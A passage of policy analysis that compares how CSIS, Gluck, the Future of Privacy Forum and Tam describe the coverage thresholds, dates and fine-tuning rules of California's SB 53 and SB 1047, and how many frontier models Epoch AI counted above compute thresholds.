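The main disagreement is over B. CSIS writes that SB 53 covers only models above 10^26 operations whose developers earned at least $500 million, which would exempt B. Gluck shows in her comparison of the two state laws that all frontier developers must issue transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to define the large tier. Gluck and the Forum are right, although Gluck also says that neither law is "scoped to apply to small developers", which is true only of the heavier duties.

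CSIS also dates SB 53's application to January 2027, a year late. Tam, in *United States*, correctly gives January 2026.

CSIS gives SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold as 10^25 operations, but the final text sets it at 3 × 10^25. A company that spent about $28 million fine-tuning B's model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be the developer of a new covered model under the lower figure but not under the actual one. CSIS also attributes the bill's narrower coverage than the EU's to the bill's cost test. The tenfold difference in compute thresholds is a better explanation, because the cost test excluded no run above 10^26 operations as long as an H100 cost more than $1.42 an hour.

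The number of real companies like A is also uncertain. According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but this probably leaves out some companies because the count includes only models with public estimates. CSIS's figures also put about eighteen models above the EU threshold of 10^25, while a trade site reported that month that Epoch AI had counted more than 30.
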